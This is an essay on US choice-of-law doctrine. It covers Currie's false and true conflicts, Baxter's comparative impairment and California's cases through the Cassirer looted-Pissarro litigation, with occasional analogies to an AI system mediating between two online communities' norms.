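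Each of the four ways of combining these readings classifies the same facts differently.

| Purpose of New Jersey's immunity | Purpose of New York's liability rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage charitable work in New Jersey | Compensate New Yorkers | False conflict, New Jersey's law applies |
| Encourage charitable work in New Jersey | Make charities careful in New York | True conflict |
| Protect charities still based in New Jersey | Compensate New Yorkers | Unprovided-for case |
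| Protect charities still based in New Jersey | Make charities careful in New York | False conflict, New York's law applies |

The majority's position is close to the first row and Jasen's to the last. The majority answered him in a one-sentence footnote stating that New York's rule also allocated losses. This has some merit, because immunity leaves the standard of care unchanged and only spares a charity from paying when it falls short. But liability also gives a charity more reason to avoid careless appointments, and New York's judges had given that as a reason for their rule.

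Jasen therefore seems right about New York's purpose but is less convincing about New Jersey's. A charity deciding in 1978 whether to run scout troops in New Jersey would have thought about its liability then, so the aim of encouraging such work does not end when the charity moves its headquarters. The second row is thus the best reading, and *Schultz* is a true conflict.

New York judges have continued to treat where victims live as decisive. In a 2005 case about a student assaulted in a teacher's Manhattan apartment, a New York court found that the "critical difference" from *Schultz* was that the Schultzes were not New Yorkers. This makes sense if New York's rule is meant only to compensate its residents, but not if it is also meant to deter wrongdoing.

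According to JURIST's *NJ high court allows some sex abuse claims against non-profits* (2006), New Jersey's own high court later held that the immunity does not bar claims of sexual abuse arising from wilful, wanton or grossly negligent conduct.

California judges have also read similar rules both ways. In *Reich*, Traynor wrote that caps on damages have "little or nothing to do with conduct". Seven years later, in *Hurtado*, the same court treated the absence of a cap as a deterrent to careless driving.

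### How easily can a judge find a second interest?

Most rules have more than one purpose, so a judge who looks for a second interest can usually find one. George collects several versions of this complaint. Maurice Rosenberg, a law professor, observed that many rules are compromises between conflicting policies. Judge Breitel of New York thought it hard enough to interpret his own state's laws without speculating about other states' policies. Even Robert Sedler, who defended interest analysis, accepted that a court that wants to apply its own law may "manufacture" an interest.

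Guest statutes show how unstable these readings can be. In 1965 New York's highest court applied Colorado's guest statute in a case much like *Babcock*, and in 1969 it called its own reading of that statute mistaken. When the court returned to Ontario's statute in 1972, as Richman describes the decision, the judges took its purpose to be protecting hosts from ungrateful guests, where Fuld had spoken of fraud on insurers. The statute's wording covers both Ontario hosts and hosts from elsewhere who give a friend a lift on an Ontario road. If its purpose is to protect only Ontario hosts, *Babcock* is still a false conflict, since Jackson was a New Yorker. If its purpose is to protect hosts from elsewhere too, Ontario had an interest and the conflict was true.

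Roosevelt (1999), in *The Myth of Choice of Law*, attacks what he calls "the myth of the false conflict" on constitutional grounds. Like Ely, he appeals to the privileges and immunities clause, which limits how far a state may favour its own people. Under his test, an outsider who relies on a state's law is entitled to the same protection as a resident if the state would have an interest had the outsider lived there.

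Roosevelt applies the test to *Grant v. McAuliffe* (1953), in which Californians collided in Arizona and the driver at fault died. Under Arizona's law the claim ended when he died, but California's law allowed the injured to sue his estate. Currie saw no Arizona interest because the estate was Californian, but he would have found one if the driver had been an Arizonan. Roosevelt argues that Arizona therefore has to offer the Californian's estate the same defence, so both states' laws give someone a right. The same reasoning would let Purcell claim the benefit of Missouri's cap. It would not change *Babcock*, since the clause does not bind Ontario.

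Kramer had suggested that Arizona could withhold its rule out of deference to California, which would reduce friction between the states. Roosevelt answers that the clause gives rights to individuals, and that no state may waive them for its citizens. He concedes that in *Grant* it would be odd for one Californian to use such a rule against another, and that Arizona can probably withhold rules that hardly affect how people behave. But he thinks there are few such rules, and concludes that some, but not all, supposed false conflicts must be true ones.

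Roosevelt's most persuasive example concerns conduct. A Californian who kept to Arizona's speed limit should be able to rely on that in court, even if the other driver was also from California. Fuld would have agreed, because he left standards of driving to the place where the driving happened. A careful interest analyst would not call that conflict false, so Roosevelt's objection is more damaging to Currie's habit of assuming that a state has no interest when none of its own people are involved. Roosevelt is also less troubled than Currie by a large number of true conflicts. Much as the draft third Restatement does, he separates whether a law gives someone a right from whose right prevails, and he expects states to disagree about the second question only rarely.

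### The Texas decisions

George studied how Texas judges use state interests in practice. The Supreme Court of Texas adopted the second Restatement's test for torts in 1979 and for most other cases in 1984. George collected 288 Texas choice-of-law decisions made since 1979 and set aside those that were decided on other grounds, such as a statute, a contract clause or a party's failure to prove foreign law. In the remaining 119, judges applied the Restatement's test or said they did.

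George found that judges in 25 of the 119 cases (21%) had treated state interests as the test itself, although the Restatement makes them one consideration among several. Federal judges did this in 17 of 69 cases and Texas state judges in 8 of 50. George counted a decision if, for example, the judge eliminated a state because it had no interest, or considered only interests. He did not count decisions that only gave interests some weight.

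His main example is *Duncan v. Cessna Aircraft* (1984). A small plane crashed in New Mexico and killed a man who lived in Texas. His widow, Carolyn Duncan, settled with the plane's owner and signed a release in Texas that also excused anyone else responsible for the crash. She then sued the manufacturer, Cessna, over the design of the seats. New Mexico would have enforced the release as written, but the court decided that under Texas law a release excuses only those it identifies. The court saw no New Mexico interest in enforcing the release, because doing so would benefit a Kansas company. It declared a false conflict and applied Texas law.

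George thinks the court reached the right result by the wrong test. Under the second Restatement, a state's lack of interest makes its law less likely to govern, but the judge still has to consider matters such as the parties' expectations. His figures therefore measure how often judges departed from their official method, and provide little evidence of whether they misjudged the purposes of the laws. He accepts that the Texas mixture of methods gives plausible results in most cases but warns that it could be seriously unfair in a few.

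Another weakness of *Duncan*, which George mentions in a footnote, is that the court did not consider Kansas law because neither side had raised it. If Kansas enforced such releases to protect its manufacturers, it was a second interested state. A judge who leaves out a state can mistake a true conflict for a false one, even if the judge is right about the purpose of every law considered.

### A stricter test

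A judge can answer much of this criticism by considering every plausible purpose of each state's rule, rather than settling on one, and calling a conflict false only when just one state has any of those purposes at stake. The conflict is then false on any reasonable reading of the laws, and the judge doesn't have to decide which reading is correct.

Traynor came close to doing this in *Reich*. As well as the protection of defendants, he considered whether Missouri's cap might influence behaviour on the state's roads, and concluded that the cap concerned only how much survivors receive. He considered whether Missouri might have local creditors to protect, but damages for wrongful death go directly to the survivors rather than to the estate, so the dead person's creditors cannot claim them. He also considered how the survivors would share the money, but none of them lived in Missouri.

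The cap might still protect anyone who has an accident in Missouri. Traynor answered that Purcell came from a state without a cap, so any insurance he had bought would not have assumed one. This is his weakest answer, because it shows that the cap would have been a windfall for Purcell but not that Missouri's legislators meant to exclude him. Still, a legislature worried about ruinous judgments has little reason to give visitors more protection than they have at home. *Reich* is clearly a false conflict, and *Babcock* is one if one accepts that Ontario was concerned with its own insurers and hosts.

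Many critics of interest analysis accept the category of false conflicts and object mainly to how Currie handled true conflicts. George cites James Martin, a conflicts scholar, who called the false conflict Currie's greatest contribution and reported that a great majority of courts had accepted it.

*Schultz* fails the stricter test for a false conflict because New Jersey and New York each had a plausible purpose at stake. The majority's best arguments for New Jersey's law were practical. Applying the law of the parties' shared home is easy, discourages forum shopping, and answers the charge that courts favour their own law. A court needs such reasons for preferring one interested state to another only when the conflict is true.

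## True conflicts, and Currie's reasons for applying the forum's law

In a true conflict, two or more states have an interest in applying their own law, so any choice of law defeats some state's purpose. The Supreme Court of Oregon faced such a conflict in 1964, when a Californian tried to collect a debt from an Oregon man who could avoid paying it under Oregon law.

### The Oregon spendthrift

An Oregon court had declared Kaufman a spendthrift and put him under a guardian. By statute, any contract he made after that was voidable unless it was for necessaries. Kaufman went to San Francisco and asked Lilienthal, who lived in California, for money to finance a joint venture selling binoculars. Lilienthal, who didn't know about the guardianship, lent him the money against two promissory notes, which Kaufman signed and was to repay in San Francisco. The guardian later declared the notes void,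 and Lilienthal sued in Oregon. California had no spendthrift law, and Kaufman's lawyer accepted that Lilienthal would probably have won in a California court.

Writing for the majority in *Lilienthal v. Kaufman*, Denecke (1964) took Oregon's statute to protect a spendthrift's family from hardship and the public from the cost of supporting them. The family was presumably in Oregon, as was the public authority that might have to pay. California wanted its creditors paid and benefited from being known as a place where contracts are binding. Each state therefore had an interest in having its own law applied.

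Most other considerations favoured Lilienthal. Kaufman had made the contract in California and was to perform it there, and many courts upheld a contract if the law of any closely connected state would do so. Denecke found that some Oregon interests also favoured Lilienthal, such as preventing fraud and preserving Oregonians' reputation for paying their debts. But the legislature had chosen to protect spendthrifts despite those interests, and a year earlier the same court had let Kaufman escape a debt to an Oregonian over another binocular deal. Denecke thought neither state's interest "clearly more important" than the other's. He wrote that courts "are instruments of state policy", so an Oregon court should carry out Oregon's policy, and Lilienthal therefore recovered nothing.

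### Why a court should apply its own law

This is the result that Currie's method requires. His argument for it has four steps:

1. Both states have legitimate policies, and each would advance its policy by applying its law.
2. To prefer one state's law on its merits, someone has to decide which policy matters more, and that is a political decision.
3. Courts have neither the authority nor the means to make that decision.
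4. A court that applies its own state's law does not have to make it.

Currie wrote that ranking the interests of two states is "a political function of a very high order", which a democracy should not leave to judges. An Oregon judge who applied California's law in a true conflict would be declaring Oregon's policy inferior. The Constitution lets Congress settle such questions by determining what effect states must give to one another's laws, but Congress had made little use of that power.

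Currie thought courts lacked the means to choose between conflicting state interests, and gave the example of a worker employed in one state and injured in another. Both states have a compensation law and a reason to apply it. He thought that even a very long brief full of social and economic evidence could not give a court all it would need to make the choice, and that this was work for a legislative committee.

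Currie later softened this part of the argument. In *The Disinterested Third State* (1963), he conceded that judges could solve such problems, being "men like legislators and diplomats, and no less intelligent", with similar ways of obtaining information. The remaining question was whether people wanted judges to do it. The case for forum law therefore depends mainly on authority, and an obvious reply is again that judges weigh competing interests whenever they develop the common law. Currie knew this and admitted that he could not say where permissible judicial lawmaking ended. But Oregon's legislature can correct Oregon's judges when they develop Oregon's law. If they weigh Oregon's interests against California's, the only legislature that answers to the people of both states is Congress.

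The last step shows only that a judge can avoid ranking the policies. Lilienthal lost his money, just as he would have if the court had declared California's policy worthless. Kramer traces Currie's rule to a court's duty to advance its own state's policies when that state has an interest in the case. The rule is thus about a judge's job and does not imply that the forum's law gives the better result.

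### The plaintiff's choice of court

If every court applies its own law in a true conflict, plaintiffs can choose the law by choosing the court. Justice Rehnquist observed in 1984, as quoted by the Cato Institute, that countless plaintiffs look for a court with favourable rules or a sympathetic local population. The Constitution does little to prevent this. Shreve points out in *Choice of Law and the Forgiving Constitution* that the Supreme Court rarely uses the Constitution against a state that favours its own law, although several clauses could easily be read to protect other states and their people.

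Other critics thought this view too narrow. According to *How Modern Choice of Law Helped to Kill the Private Attorney General*, some scholars argued that advancing state interests was only one of several purposes of choice of law. Alfred Hill recalled being incredulous that Currie could think centuries of learning on the subject wholly irrelevant. Justice Goodwin, dissenting in *Lilienthal v. Kaufman*, called the decision a step back "toward the balkanization of the law of contracts".

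Currie agreed that uniform results were desirable but denied that judges could produce them without sacrificing too much. Judges applying the territorial rules sacrificed state interests in pursuit of uniformity, often without mentioning those interests. They also evaded the rules, for instance by reclassifying a tort case as a contract case, so the law was uncertain anyway. By 1963 Currie thought that scholars had put "far too much emphasis" on uniformity and predictability, and he wanted Congress to step in only where a specific problem clearly required one answer nationwide.

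These replies work well against the territorial method, but they are weaker against any approach that different courts could apply with the same result. They also don't help someone deciding whether to make a loan. Even if Lilienthal had known about the guardianship and both states' laws, he could not have known which law would govern until somebody sued.

### Reading a law with restraint

Currie wanted judges who saw two possible interests to look more closely before declaring a true conflict. He wrote that the prospect of a conflict is itself a reason to reconsider a broad reading of the forum's law and look for "a more moderate and restrained interpretation". If the law's purpose does not require applying it to the case, the other state's law can govern. His model was a 1961 decision of the California Supreme Court.

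Louis Bernkrant and his fellow plaintiffs, who lived in Nevada, had bought an apartment building in Las Vegas from John Granrud. In July 1954 they still owed him about $24,000. Granrud wanted cash for a trailer park, so at a meeting in Las Vegas he promised that if they refinanced and paid a substantial part of the debt, he would cancel in his will whatever they still owed when he died. They took out a new loan, paid him $13,114.20 and spent another $800.90 on the refinancing. Granrud died in March 1956, by then a resident of Los Angeles County. His will didn't mention the debt, of which $6,425 remained.

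California's statute of frauds, which requires certain contracts to be in writing, invalidated oral promises to provide for someone by will. Nevada's statute had no such provision. In *Bernkrant v. Fowler*, Traynor (1961) took the purpose of California's rule to be protecting estates from false claims about what the dead had promised. The estate of Granrud, who had made the promise, was in a California court, so the legislature could constitutionally have applied the rule to the contract, but it had not specified whether the rule covered contracts with substantial ties to another state.

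Traynor concluded that California's rule did not cover this case. If Granrud had lived in Nevada in 1954, nobody could have expected the buyers to study California law in case he moved. The trial court had made no finding on where he lived then, and he already had a California bank account, but Traynor thought the answer should be the same even if he lived in California. California would have an interest in applying its rule only if Granrud stayed there until he died, so the buyers would have had to check the law of every state to which he might move. On this reading the two laws did not conflict, and the buyers won. All six of Traynor's colleagues agreed, and Currie remarked that everybody except the losing party seemed delighted.

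Some scholars thought that Traynor had weighed the two states' interests and called it interpretation. Willis Reese, who was drafting the second Restatement, argued that judges who claim to be following a legislature's intentions in such cases are pretending. Currie conceded that restrained interpretation and weighing are essentially the same function, a point he credited to Hill. He still preferred interpretation because it encourages the legislature to correct the court, whereas a ruling that another state's interest is weightier discourages correction. The advantage seems slight, since a legislature can pass a statute after either kind of decision.

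Currie's more important concession was that cases like *Bernkrant* are not false conflicts in the way *Babcock* is. He thought reasonable people could hardly disagree that only New York had an interest in *Babcock*, but they could disagree about whether California should assert one in *Bernkrant*, where the conflict disappeared only because the court decided not to. He described the cases as a continuum without clear boundaries. Counting *Bernkrant* among the false conflicts therefore exaggerates how many conflicts were unreal from the start.

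Goodwin thought the Oregon court could have done the same for Lilienthal, and cited *Bernkrant*. He saw nothing in Oregon's policy that justified extending it to innocent lenders elsewhere. Justice O'Connell, who had voted against Kaufman in the earlier case but now felt bound by it, answered that the legislature had no evident reason to protect California creditors better than Oregon ones. His view is more convincing. If the spendthrift law did not cover out-of-state lenders, Kaufman could still ruin his family by borrowing in San Francisco, which would defeat much of the law's purpose.

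### When a purpose has no natural limit

Oregon's law protects particular families and public funds, most of them in Oregon. The interest behind an abortion ban is harder to confine to one state, because the ban's supporters regard abortion as killing. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the US Supreme Court returned the regulation of abortion to the states, some of which now ban it while others protect it. Michalski, in *How to Survive the Culture Wars* (2023), shows that the two sides disagree about which state is overreaching. If a doctor prescribes abortion pills by video to a patient in a state with a ban, one side blames the state that licensed the doctor and the other blames the state that punishes the doctor.

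Suppose a woman travels from a state that bans abortion to one that allows it, and ends her pregnancy there. By the reasoning Currie applied to Massachusetts wives, her home state still has an interest if its ban is meant to protect its own unborn children. Michalski asks when other states would have to recognise a fetus as domiciled in a state that gives it legal personhood, and this interest may depend on the answer.

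The purpose of an abortion law may be wider still. Someone who believes that abortion is killing has just as much reason to object when the woman and the clinic are both in New York, and someone who believes that every woman has a right to an abortion has the same reason to care about women in Texas. If judges follow these purposes as far as they extend, even a wholly local abortion creates a true conflict. The limit has to come from something other than purpose, such as respect for another state's authority over events within its borders. Some community norms are also meant to apply everywhere.

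Restrained reading can help if a statute does not specify its territorial reach. A judge could reasonably take a ban to cover only abortions within the state, since its drafters were probably thinking of local clinics. But Traynor allowed for "a plain legislative direction to the contrary", and Currie insisted that legislatures have the last word. Legislatures on both sides of the abortion conflict have since given such directions. Several states have passed shield laws, which protect abortion providers from other states' penalties, and those of Massachusetts (2022) and New York (2023) expressly cover remote care wherever the patient is. A Texas law in force since December 2025 lets private citizens sue people who send abortion pills into the state, for at least $100,000. A judge cannot limit such laws to conduct within the state without disregarding their text.

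In December 2024, Texas's attorney general sued Margaret Carpenter, a New York doctor, for prescribing pills to a Texas woman. A Texas judge ordered her to pay a $100,000 penalty in February 2025, and in March a New York county clerk refused to register the judgment, citing the shield law. Officials in each state had followed their own state's law, which left the conflict unresolved. Currie expected this, writing that such a conflict "must remain unresolved, unless it can be resolved by political action". Michalski thinks existing doctrine offers little help here because scholars and courts developed it for private disputes. Suits by private citizens under the new Texas law will more closely resemble the cases Currie had in mind, though.

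### An adviser without a forum

In each of these disputes, the court's own state had an interest in applying its law. Currie also considered courts whose states had no interest. In *Kilberg v. Northeast Airlines* (1961), which he regarded as a true conflict, a New Yorker had died in a crash in Massachusetts, where the airline was based. Massachusetts limited damages for wrongful death and New York did not. Currie asked how a Connecticut court should decide such a case.

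When the forum state had no interest of its own, Currie first suggested dismissing the case, if that was fair, so that the plaintiff could sue in an interested state. An AI system serving two communities could similarly refer a question to their moderators, though the person who asked would then have to wait for help.

Currie next suggested checking that the conflict was real. He praised a federal judge in Maryland, Roszel Thomsen, for doing this in *LaChance v. Service Trucking* (1963). A couple from Maine had collided in North Carolina with a Maryland company's truck. The wife sued the company, which demanded that her husband, the driver, contribute to any damages. North Carolina allowed this, but Maine did not because it barred wives from suing their husbands. The bar was meant partly to keep the peace at home and partly, Thomsen supposed, to stop couples from colluding against insurers.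 Thomsen noticed that the husband was suing the company too. The couple were on the same side, and neither wanted him found at fault, so Maine's purposes were not at stake and the company's claim could proceed. An AI system can examine two communities' norms this way without belonging to either. Its reading will not be authoritative, but Currie accepted the same limitation for a court interpreting other states' laws.

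If the conflict persisted, Currie saw two ways to decide the case. The judge could imagine being Congress and choose the more enlightened rule, but only when the forum had no interest. Or the judge could apply the forum's law, if it matched one of the two conflicting laws, because it embodied what the forum's lawmakers thought was just. Currie leaned towards the second, calling himself "a pretty old-fashioned fellow".

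An AI system has no equivalent of that law. Its developer may have given it rules, but neither community made them, and it has no duty to advance one community's purposes over the other's. If the bereavement group and the medical forum both have a real stake in how the assistant rewrites the woman's post, the assistant can't default to its own side's norm, because it has no side. It has to compare the two norms, perhaps by asking which community's purpose it would hinder more by setting that community's norm aside.

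## Comparative impairment: which purpose would suffer more

Comparative impairment is a way of resolving true conflicts in which the judge asks how much each state's purpose would suffer if its law were not applied, then applies the law of the state whose purpose would suffer more. William Baxter, a law professor at Stanford, proposed the approach in *Choice of Law and the Federal System* (1963). He agreed with Currie about false conflicts, but he thought judges could do better in true conflicts than apply the forum's law, without ranking policies as Currie refused to do.

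### Baxter's proposal

Baxter distinguished a law's internal objective from its external one. The internal objective is what the state wants to achieve in purely local cases, such as sparing an Oregon spendthrift's family from hardship. The external objective is to achieve the same thing in cases that also involve other states. In a true conflict, two states' external objectives are incompatible. Baxter would have the judge apply the law of the state whose internal objective would suffer more if its law were not applied in cases of that kind.

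The judge therefore has to think about a category of disputes as well as the parties in court. To see why two states might accept this, suppose Oregon and California bargain in advance over 100 expected disputes between Oregon spendthrifts and California lenders, 90 over loans made in Oregon and 10 over loans made in California. Every dispute is equally important to Oregon because each puts a family at risk, so each is worth 1 point to Oregon. California cares most about loans made in California, where a lender has little reason to think about Oregon law, so each dispute over those loans is worth 3 points to California and each of the others is worth 0.2. A state gets its points for a dispute whenever its law governs.

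| Arrangement | Oregon's total (out of 100) | California's total (out of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Courts apply their own law, and each state hears half the disputes of each kind | 50 | 24 |
| Each state's law governs the loans made there | 90 | 30 |

Both states do better by dividing the disputes according to where the lender made the loan. Each gives up cases that matter little to it, and nobody has to decide whether protecting families is more important than paying creditors. Both states would still want the deal if all of California's scores were ten times higher, because each compares the deal only with what it would otherwise get.

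Baxter asks judges to decide how far each law should extend, which a judge can do even if he thinks spendthrift laws are foolish. Judges in a few states instead openly ask which of the two laws is better.

The bargain works only if the states value the categories differently. If a State B boat owner injures a State A passenger, neither the insurer's saving under the cap nor the passenger's loss depends on which side of the lake the accident happens, so the two states gain nothing by dividing such accidents by place. There may also be several bargains that both states would accept. California could demand ten of the loans made in Oregon as well, which would leave Oregon with 80 and California with 32. Both would still be better off than under forum law, and the scores don't show which bargain is right.

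A judge deciding a single case also cannot offer anything in return to the state whose law is not applied. A California judge who defers to Oregon has no assurance that Oregon's judges will defer to California in a later case. California and Louisiana use versions of Baxter's approach, but most states do not.

### California's three steps

The Supreme Court of California adopted comparative impairment in 1976. A judge there now proceeds as follows:

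1. Compare the states' laws on the particular issue.
2. If they differ, ask whether each state has an interest.
3. If both do, compare how much each state's purpose would suffer under the other's law, and apply the law of the state that would lose more.

The first two steps are essentially Currie's. In *Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection Foundation* (2024), which concerned a looted painting, the Ninth Circuit drew several factors for the comparison in the last step from the California cases. Judges consider whether a state still actively holds to its law and where the relevant conduct took place. They also consider whether applying the other state's law would defeat only part of a state's purpose, perhaps because the two laws overlap. They may not ask which rule is "better or worthier".

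### A Nevada bar and a Louisiana accident

The Supreme Court of California adopted the approach in *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (1976). Harrah's, a club in Nevada near the border, advertised for customers in California. In July 1971 a Californian couple drank there. While driving them home, the wife hit Richard Bernhard, a Californian motorcyclist, in California. Bernhard sued the club, alleging that the couple had drunk there until they were obviously drunk. California let victims sue a tavern that had served an obviously drunk customer, and Nevada did not. The trial judge dismissed the claim, and Nevada's attorney general backed the club on appeal.

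Justice Sullivan, writing for a unanimous court, found a true conflict and applied California law, which allowed Bernhard to sue. Nevada's rule was meant to protect its tavern keepers from unlimited liability, and California's was meant to protect people from drunk drivers. California's purpose would suffer badly if its rule exempted bars that attract Californians across the border, because those customers drive home. Nevada's would suffer less, because only tavern keepers who actively sought Californian customers would be liable. Sullivan added that serving a drunk customer was already a crime in Nevada, so California's law did not impose "an entirely new duty".

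The point about overlapping duties is weaker than it looks. California was not asking Nevada's bars to behave differently, but it was requiring the very payments that Nevada's rule on civil claims was meant to spare them. The overlap had also ended by the time Sullivan wrote in 1976. Nevada had abolished the offence in 1973, after the crash, as a California appeal court noted in *Cable v. Sahara Tahoe Corp* (1979).

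California also gave up its policy within two years of its judges preferring it to Nevada's in *Bernhard*. In 1978 its Supreme Court extended liability to private hosts who serve drunken guests. The legislature responded that year by abolishing almost all such liability, and named *Bernhard* among the decisions it was rejecting. The *Bernhard* judges could hardly have foreseen this, but it shows how hard it is for a court to judge a state's commitment to a policy.

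In *Offshore Rental v. Continental Oil* (1978), the same court considered a California company's suit against Continental Oil for the value of an officer's lost services. The company had sent the officer to Louisiana, where he was injured on Continental Oil's premises. Louisiana did not allow employers to bring such claims, but an old section of California's Civil Code may have. The court assumed that it did, which gave California an interest in protecting its employers. Louisiana had an interest in encouraging businesses to invest there.

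The court applied Louisiana's law. No California court had squarely held that the section covered business employees, and none had recently considered the question, so the judges concluded that California had "exhibited little concern" for the policy. They also reasoned that a company that sends its people into Louisiana accepts the risks there and should not expect to impose a liability that Louisiana law does not recognize. The decision shows that comparative impairment is more than a disguised preference for forum law, since California judges ruled against a California company.

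The judges also called California's statute "archaic and isolated" and Louisiana's position "prevalent and progressive". Disuse is good evidence that a state cares little about a law, but isolation is not, because a state that keeps a rule its neighbours have dropped may care about it more than they ever did. Calling a law progressive is no evidence of how much a state would lose by giving way, and it praises the law's content, which the court had said it would not judge.

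### Recorded calls and old asbestos

The most careful use of the approach is in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006). Brokers at the firm's Atlanta office had recorded calls with clients in California without telling them, and two of the clients sued for damages and an order to stop the practice. California law requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to a recording, while Georgia law requires only one person's consent, which can be that of the person recording. People differ in the same way over whose consent an AI assistant needs to record a meeting.

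The Supreme Court of California found a true conflict and compared what each state would lose if the other's law governed. Under Georgia's law, companies could escape California's privacy rule by making their calls from another state. Georgia would lose little under California's law, because the rule would affect only calls with Californians and a broker could comply by mentioning the recording at the start, which Georgia allows. The court therefore held that California's law governed future calls.

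The court treated past calls differently. Georgia had a legitimate interest in protecting people who had reasonably relied on its law when acting there, and awarding damages would have defeated that interest. Refusing damages would impair California's interest less, because its main aim was to stop secret recording and companies now knew the rule. The clients could therefore seek an order against further recording, but not damages for calls the firm had already recorded.

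*Kearney* comes closest to the bargain that Oregon and California might strike. By dividing the dispute between past and future, the judges let each state prevail where its purpose was most at stake, and they did not have to decide whether privacy is worth more than commercial convenience. The division disadvantaged clients whose privacy the firm had already invaded. It also depended on the earlier uncertainty about which law applied, so a firm that secretly recorded Californians after 2006 could not claim to have been surprised.

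Reliance became even more important in *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). In 1957 Terry McCann was living in Oklahoma, where he breathed asbestos at a refinery while workers installed a Foster Wheeler boiler. He later moved to California and developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Oklahoma law barred such claims a fixed number of years after construction, however late the illness appeared, while California law would have let him sue.

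The court applied Oklahoma's law, which ended the claim. It wrote that a state "ordinarily has the predominant interest" in regulating conduct inside its borders, and that a business cannot know or control where someone it may have harmed will later live. If moving to California could revive a claim, Oklahoma could not assure companies that its time limit would protect them. The court thought California would lose less because the state should take a "restrained view" of its interest in helping residents harmed elsewhere.

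McCann lost his claim entirely because his illness appeared long after Oklahoma's time limit had passed. The reasoning makes sense only if the judge considers categories of cases, as Baxter intended. California kept its rule for people exposed to asbestos in the state and gave it up in cases where its only connection was that the victim had moved there.

### The looted Pissarro

Camille Pissarro's painting of a wet afternoon on the Rue Saint-Honoré hung in Lilly Neubauer's home in Berlin until 1939. She was Jewish and needed a visa to leave Germany. A dealer appointed by the Nazi government made her sell him the painting for 900 Reichsmarks, about $360, which went into an account she could not use. After the war she believed the painting was lost or destroyed, and in 1958 she accepted 120,000 Deutschmarks from West Germany as compensation.

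In 1951 a Beverly Hills gallery brought the painting to California, where it stayed for about a year before going to a collector in St. Louis. Baron Hans Heinrich Thyssen-Bornemisza bought it in New York in 1976 for $275,000. It has been on show in Madrid since 1992, and in 1993 a foundation created by the Spanish state bought the baron's collection for $350 million. Neubauer's grandson and heir, Claude Cassirer, moved to California in 1980. He learned where the painting was in 2000 and sued the foundation in Los Angeles in 2005.

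Nobody disputes that the Nazis stole the painting. Under California law a thief cannot pass good title to anyone, even an honest buyer, and an owner has six years to sue a museum after discovering where stolen art is. Spanish law makes a possessor the owner after three years in good faith or six years without it, though the period is longer for thieves and people who knowingly receive stolen goods. Cassirer's family would win under California law and lose under Spanish law.

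In 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal courts hearing the case had to use California's approach to choice of law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asked the Supreme Court of California which state's interest would suffer more. The California court voted six to one in August 2023 to decline to answer.

In January 2024, the Ninth Circuit decided that Spain's interest would suffer more. Judge Bea found that both governments were committed to their laws, since each had filed a brief asking the court to apply its own. He gave most attention to where events took place. The foundation had bought and displayed the painting in Spain, while California's interest rested on Claude Cassirer's move there when the family thought the painting was gone. As in *McCann*, a possessor in Spain could not know where an earlier owner might settle. The foundation had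 also planned with Spanish law in mind, requiring the baron to pledge certain paintings as security for three years, the period after which a good-faith possessor becomes the owner.

Bea also argued that applying Spanish law would only partly defeat California's purpose, because some theft victims lose their claims under California's own time limit and Spain makes it harder for knowing receivers to gain ownership. William Dodge, in *Ninth Circuit Decides Cassirer in Favor of Spain* (Transnational Litigation Blog), pointed out that one could just as easily reverse this argument, because Spanish law also leaves some buyers without ownership and California's time limit also protects possessors eventually. He is right, so the argument shows little about which state would lose more.

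Judge Callahan agreed with the legal result but wrote that it was "at odds with [her] moral compass". She thought Spain should have returned the painting voluntarily because it had endorsed two international declarations on Nazi-looted art. Her vote is some evidence that a judge can compare impairments without simply enforcing her own values.

### Judge Graber's count

Six months later, in July 2024, the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection Foundation*. In a statement attached to the order, Judge Graber, joined by Judge Paez, applied the same test and found it "clear" that California's law should govern.

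She started with the history of the two laws. Spain's rule dates from 1889, covers all personal property and has never changed. California's legislature wrote its time limit in 2010 specifically for stolen art, after the courts struck down an earlier attempt. She then compared how many cases each state would lose. Hardly any of the thousands or millions of property transactions in Spain each year involve art stolen by the Nazis, so applying California's law would barely affect Spain's purpose, but applying Spanish law would "eviscerate" California's.

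This comparison depends on counting the two laws differently. Graber measured Spain's loss against all sales of personal property, but California's against claims for looted art. California's rule that thieves cannot pass title is as general as Spain's rule on possession, and applying Spanish law here would displace it in only a tiny share of the thefts it covers. If one counts only looted art, applying California law would override Spain's law in every such case that a Californian brings, while applying Spanish law would still leave California's law governing claims over art in California's own museums. Most of the difference between the two losses disappears when both are measured against the same category. Graber's method would also reward legislatures for writing narrow laws, because a few cases make up a large share of what a narrow law covers.

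Her distinction between *Cassirer* and the earlier cases is better. McCann had lived in Oklahoma, and Offshore Rental had sent its officer to Louisiana. The Cassirers had never taken the painting to Spain, so nobody could say they had accepted the risks of Spanish law. That removes one reason for deferring to Spain, though a buyer's need to plan is still a reason to do so.

Graber also doubted that the foundation deserved much protection as a buyer. She said the trial judge had found only that it did not actually know of the theft, not that it acted in good faith. Someone had removed labels from the painting, which one witness compared to filing the serial number off a stolen gun. A torn label showed that the painting had been in Berlin. If Spain aims to protect careful buyers, the foundation is a poor example of one. But Spain's six-year rule also protects possessors without good faith,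 which suggests that Spain also aims to end old disputes.

Both Graber and *Lost and Found*, an article in a student law review, argue that Spain's pledges to help return looted art belonged in the comparison. Bea had treated the family's appeal to international opinion as an attack on the merit of Spain's law, but Spain's own pledges are evidence of what Spain wants. That evidence is weaker because Spain spent two decades in court trying to keep this painting.

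### The legislatures step in

The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Denies Rehearing En Banc in Cassirer* noted that California's legislature was already considering a bill that might change the outcome when the court refused to rehear the case. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2024. The statute requires courts to apply California law whenever a California resident sues to recover stolen art from a museum, regardless of earlier decisions, and it names the Cassirer litigation. On 10 March 2025, the US Supreme Court set aside the ruling for Spain so that judges could reconsider the case under the new statute. On 30 April, the Ninth Circuit returned the case to the trial court in Los Angeles (*Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection Foundation*, 2025).

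Congress then also amended the federal Holocaust Expropriated Art Recovery Act. The amendment, signed on 13 April 2026, covers claims that were still pending that day. Lufkin's *Challenges mounting to US laws enacted to aid recovery of Nazi-looted art* (2026) explains that it bars possessors from relying on defences based on the passage of time, including the Spanish rule under which the foundation had won. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *The New HEAR Act* suggests that the amendment may give the Cassirers a further route to the painting, and the family argues that it settles the case.

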